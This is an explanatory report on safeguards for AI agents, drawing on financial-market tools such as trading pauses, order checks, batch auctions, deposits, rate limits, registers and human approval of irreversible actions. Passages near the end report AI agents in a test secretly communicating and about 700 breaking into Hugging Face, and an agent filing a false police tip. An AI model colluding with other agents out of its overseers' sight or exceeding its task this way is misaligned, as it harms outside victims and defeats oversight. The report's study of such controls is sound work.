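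It is hard to tell whether trading pauses calm prices, because exchanges pause shares that are already unstable. Kasahara and Yamada (2026), in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, addressed this problem using the Tokyo Stock Exchange, which sets its price limits in yen. If two shares have the same 30-yen limit, a 2.5% rise pauses the one priced at 1,500 yen but not the one priced at 1,000 yen, so researchers can compare similar moves with and without a pause. In data on 500 large companies from 2014 to 2021, pauses reduced later volatility and narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices.

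Traders in Tokyo can keep sending orders during a trading pause. On March 13, 2020, as the pandemic hit markets, Toyota's shares would have opened at 5,850 yen, but the exchange delayed trading for nine minutes. New orders arrived during the delay, and the shares opened at 5,926 yen. Pauses helped less with volatile shares that had been falling, especially when the whole market was falling, which is when investors most need them.

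By contrast, Hautsch and Horvath (2019), in *How effective are trading pauses?*, found that pauses on the US exchange Nasdaq helped traders find a price but made it more volatile afterwards. They compared the pauses with similar episodes from before the rule existed, so other changes in the market may have affected the result. The US pauses also differ from Tokyo's, which mostly happen at the opening and end as soon as enough opposing orders arrive. US pauses have a fixed length and mostly affect small, rarely traded shares.

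A market-wide trading halt may cause some of the selling it is supposed to stop. US exchanges halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close. Investors who fear being unable to sell during a halt may sell just before it, which pushes the index closer to the threshold. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models the effect and finds that volatility in market data rose faster as the threshold came closer, as the model predicts. China introduced a 5% threshold in January 2016 and soon abolished it, after trading was halted on two of the first four days, according to Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*.

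But volatility would probably rise near the threshold anyway, since a market that has fallen 6% has usually had bad news. *Circuit Breakers and Market Quality*, published by the exchanges' trade body, examined March 2020, when US exchanges halted trading four times in ten days. It found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts and that returns steadied afterwards. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that volatility rose when trading resumed, but that the halts brought in buyers for the worst-hit shares. Four halts in one crisis are too few to settle the question. The Tokyo evidence is stronger, but it covers only single shares.

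For a pause to help, someone also has to use it. In Tokyo, other traders sent the orders that moved the price back. Stopping a group of AI agents for five minutes would achieve little if nobody checked what they had been doing.

### Checks before an order goes out

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) also requires US brokers to check orders before sending them to an exchange and to block any that look erroneous or exceed preset limits.

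The trading firm Knight Capital lacked adequate checks of this kind. On August 1, 2012, after a faulty update, its program stopped registering when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more. The SEC (2013) found that the program sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 from customers, and that the firm lost over $460 million. Comparing outgoing and incoming orders would have revealed the problem almost at once, since the program sent about 19,000 orders for each customer order. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

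A fixed limit is harder to set. Chiodo and Müller (2025), in *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions*, suggest that an automatic shutoff at $1 million of trades per minute could have saved Knight. But it would also keep interrupting any broker that normally trades more than $390 million over a US trading day. Another firm set its limits "so high that it rendered them ineffective", according to the SEC order described in Mondaq's *SEC Settles Charges With Firm for Market Access Rule Violations*. The SEC blamed that firm for at least 15 market disruptions in under two years.

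Comparing actions with the original request avoids this problem and takes almost no time. It would suit AI agents too, since a program can easily detect that an agent asked to book one flight is about to book 50.

### Taking away the reward for being first

Most exchanges process orders first come, first served. When news makes an offer out of date, another trader can still accept it at the old price by reaching the exchange before the trader who made it withdraws it. If ten equally fast traders see the news and one of them made the offer, there is a 90% chance that one of the other nine gets there first. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, describes the result as a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm has to pay for faster equipment because its rivals do, and investors cover the cost.

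*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposed *frequent batch auctions*, in which an exchange would collect orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, and then clear them together at one price. Arriving slightly earlier within the period would give no advantage. An order would wait a twentieth of a second on average, which no person would notice.

The possible savings are substantial. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) cites research finding that such races made up about 20% of trading volume in large London shares and cost investors roughly $5 for every $100,000 traded.

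The Taiwan Stock Exchange removed a limit on speed in March 2020, when it replaced five-second batches with continuous trading. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) found that, among the 100 largest companies, trading costs rose for the busiest shares and hardly changed for the least busy. Aldridge cites a later study in which shares in small and medium-sized companies became easier to trade, though individual investors in smaller shares lost more. Batches may therefore suit busy shares best. The switch came at the start of the pandemic, which the 2021 paper tried to allow for by using Korean shares as a comparison.

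Few exchanges want to switch to trading in batches, because they earn money from trading volume and from selling faster connections. Volume in Taiwan rose after the batches ended. Batches also delay the effect of news on prices.

Batching slows a feedback loop, but the delay alone doesn't stop it. At ten rounds a second, the 38-fold growth in the earlier example with 12 forecasting systems would take two seconds. In a comment to the US futures regulator, Budish and colleagues argued that batching would also attract more orders, making small flash crashes less likely. If each trade then moves the price less, the gap grows by a smaller factor each round.

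The idea also works outside finance. A fund that gives grants to the first eligible applicants rewards whoever has the fastest agent, but it can avoid this by setting a deadline and reading all the applications afterward.

### Caps, deposits and rate limits

A cap such as STOC's five papers per author is simple to enforce, but it doesn't depend on the quality of the papers. An author with eight sound results has to hold three back, even though another author can submit five poor ones.

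A refundable deposit puts more of the cost on poor submissions. In the earlier example, a project pays $500 for each real security flaw, and a careless sender spends $1 per report and finds a real flaw 1% of the time. Suppose a careful researcher spends $300 worth of time on a report that has an 80% chance of being accepted. The project then asks for a $20 deposit with each report and returns it if the flaw is real.

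| Average per report | Careless sender | Careful researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | $5 | $400 |
| Cost of writing | $1 | $300 |
| Profit without a deposit | $4 | $100 |
| Deposit lost | $19.80 | $4 |
| Profit with a deposit | −$15.80 | $96 |

Someone who wanted to send 1,000 careless reports would also need $20,000 in advance. Even a deposit of $5 would make careless reports unprofitable. A non-refundable fee of $5 would do the same, but the careful researcher would pay it on every report instead of losing a deposit on one in five.

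However, a student who finds a real flaw can't report it if they can't spare a $20 deposit for the weeks a review may take, while an employee of a large security company would hardly notice the sum. The project could waive the deposit for people who have already had a report accepted, but that wouldn't help newcomers. It could give everyone one free report, but a careless sender could then open 1,000 accounts and send a report from each. If the project pays no reward, as at curl, volunteers would also be risking money with no chance of earning any.

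*Rate limits* restrict how many requests a program can send to a website or other service in a given time. For the 1,000 agents in the earlier example, a limit of ten actions an hour instead of 60 would cut the harmful actions before detection from 144 to 24. It would also slow most jobs, so it is better to limit actions that affect other people than to limit the agents' reasoning. For instance, a strict limit on contact with outside websites would barely have delayed OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents, because most of their work was mathematics.

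### Knowing whose agent it is

An owner can avoid a rate limit by opening more accounts, so limits work better when a website knows who is behind each agent. Chiodo and Müller propose a public register of important automated systems, showing who controls each one and how it behaves. They would also license developers and companies that deploy such systems, and require automatic shutoffs.

Their argument is based on the number of pairs that could interact. Twenty systems form 190 pairs and ten form 45, so halving the number of systems removes about three quarters of the pairs. If a register covers a share r of a large number of systems, this share of pairs has no registered member:

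unregistered pairs = (1 − r)²

Registering 10% of systems would deal with 19% of pairs, and registering 70% would deal with 91%. This assumes all pairs are equally risky and that controlling one member of a pair is enough.

In 2011, a bookseller's program on Amazon set its price for a biology textbook at 0.9963 times a second seller's price, while the second seller's program set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. The price rose by about 27% a day until it reached $23.7 million. The loop ended when one seller switched off its program, so controlling one of the two programs was enough to stop it. A register wouldn't have stopped it unless somebody had been looking for such loops.

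Chiodo and Müller expect companies to object that registration would reveal trade secrets, so the two propose requiring it only above some level of scale or risk. People who mean harm wouldn't register. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* warns that a group of agents could use several companies' models and dozens of cloud providers, which would make the group extremely hard to dismantle.

### Approving only the actions that are hard to undo

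Requiring a person to approve every action soon becomes impractical. The 1,000 agents in the example take 1.44 million actions a day. If each approval took one minute, the work would require 3,000 people working eight hours a day. One action in 10,000 is harmful, so each person would see a harmful one about every 21 working days, and would probably have stopped reading carefully by then.

Suppose the owner instead requires approval only for actions that are hard to undo, such as sending money, deleting records or submitting official forms. If one in 5,000 actions is of this kind, there are 288 requests a day, and three reviewers sharing the work can spend five minutes on each. If half of the 144 harmful actions are among these requests, a quarter of the requests are harmful, which gives the reviewers a good reason to stay alert.

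The other 72 harmful actions still go ahead, so the amount of harm prevented depends on how the owner sorts the actions. A rule covering payments and deletions would have missed Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police, but a rule covering any form on a government website would have caught it. Sorting by type also misses harm that builds up from small steps, such as a long series of price changes.

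Owners can reduce the number of approvals by making more actions reversible. An agent could save emails as drafts, hold payments for a day or keep deleted files in a folder for a month. This may disadvantage other people, such as a supplier who waits longer for payment. The SEC points out that when a trade is cancelled, a dealer who has already made a second trade to offset it may have to reverse the second trade at a loss.

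### Using different models

An organisation can use models from different companies when the same mistake in many places would be especially harmful, as in screening job applicants or checking agents' actions. This raises costs and helps only to the extent that the models make different errors. More accurate models tend to share more errors, so an organisation that wants variety may have to accept a less accurate model.

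A weaker model can put its user at a disadvantage. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude agents bought and sold items for 69 employees. In two simulated runs, the same broken folding bike sold for $65 with the stronger model and $38 with the weaker one. People with the weaker agent didn't notice they were doing worse.

Market concentration makes variety harder to get. Six models handle most of the traffic on OpenRouter, so thousands of firms choosing separately may still have only a few kinds of error among them. Each firm benefits from buying the best model it can, but others bear most of the harm from shared errors. A regulator or a large public buyer would therefore have more reason than a single firm to pay for variety.

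### Should large groups of agents be illegal?

Davenport (2026) argues in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* that governments should outlaw large swarms of agents. Davenport, who co-wrote a book on AI agents, thinks people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten and can't rely on agents to monitor each other. One of his examples is a test of 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately. They found a way to communicate and exchanged 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 went on to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

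That case supports his concern about monitoring, but it also shows why a ban would be hard to write. OpenAI had not set up the agents as a group, so a ban on deliberate swarms might not have applied. A company could also run 1,000 separate groups of nine. And a ban would have prevented useful projects, such as the Navier–Stokes proof, in which a computer could check the result without anyone following each agent.

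In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) argue that the rules and incentives for interactions between agents deserve more investment, as much as the training of each model. They imagine 100 fishing boats whose captains hear that whales are nearby. Ninety turn back, and the other ten return with full nets. Next time, fewer captains may turn back. Well-behaved agents could lose out to others in the same way. US price bands are already a shared rule of this kind, because they apply to every trader, whatever program the trader uses.

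Others suggest institutions that could make such rules work. Researchers at SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, propose neutral test environments where agents from different companies can interact, and norms for the agents' behavior. Baronchelli prefers several institutions with different powers to a single authority, and asks whether a person harmed by many agents' combined decisions could reach someone able to remedy the harm.

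These proposals address different dangers. Davenport's ban would apply mainly to one owner's large group, which the owner can usually shut down. It would do nothing about 12 shops that each run one pricing program, where no single owner can stop the loop. Rules for the shared market could help in that case, but they would not stop 1,200 agents from breaking into a website during a company's own test.

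### The cost of slowing down alone

A firm that limits its agents while its rivals don't may lose customers, and a country that limits AI research may fall behind one that doesn't. This prisoner's dilemma, which also arises in high-speed trading, is a serious objection to voluntary limits on speed.

The objection that limits put a firm at a disadvantage is weaker when the limits also protect that firm. A check on its orders would have saved Knight Capital far more money than the delay would have lost. Approving 288 actions a day takes three employees, whose salaries a firm running 1,000 agents can probably afford. A rule that applies to every firm, such as the price bands on US exchanges, also removes much of the disadvantage. But no authority can impose such a rule on every country, so the objection remains strongest for AI research and military uses, where countries compete.

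### What US law does about agents' actions

US regulators are applying older laws to agents' unintended actions. The Federal Trade Commission is using its existing power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices. It has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI and reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government early access to leading models, but disclaims any licensing requirement (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, October 2026).

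Members of Congress have proposed three major bills to regulate AI, none of which had become law by December 4, 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

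The SAFE AI Act deals most directly with agents, because it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. It is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Liability would give developers a financial reason to add checks and shutoffs. It suits cases such as the break-in at Hugging Face, where one company's agents harmed an identifiable victim. It would be much harder to apply when a dozen companies' systems push up a price together, because each system might have been harmless alone and a court would have to divide the blame.
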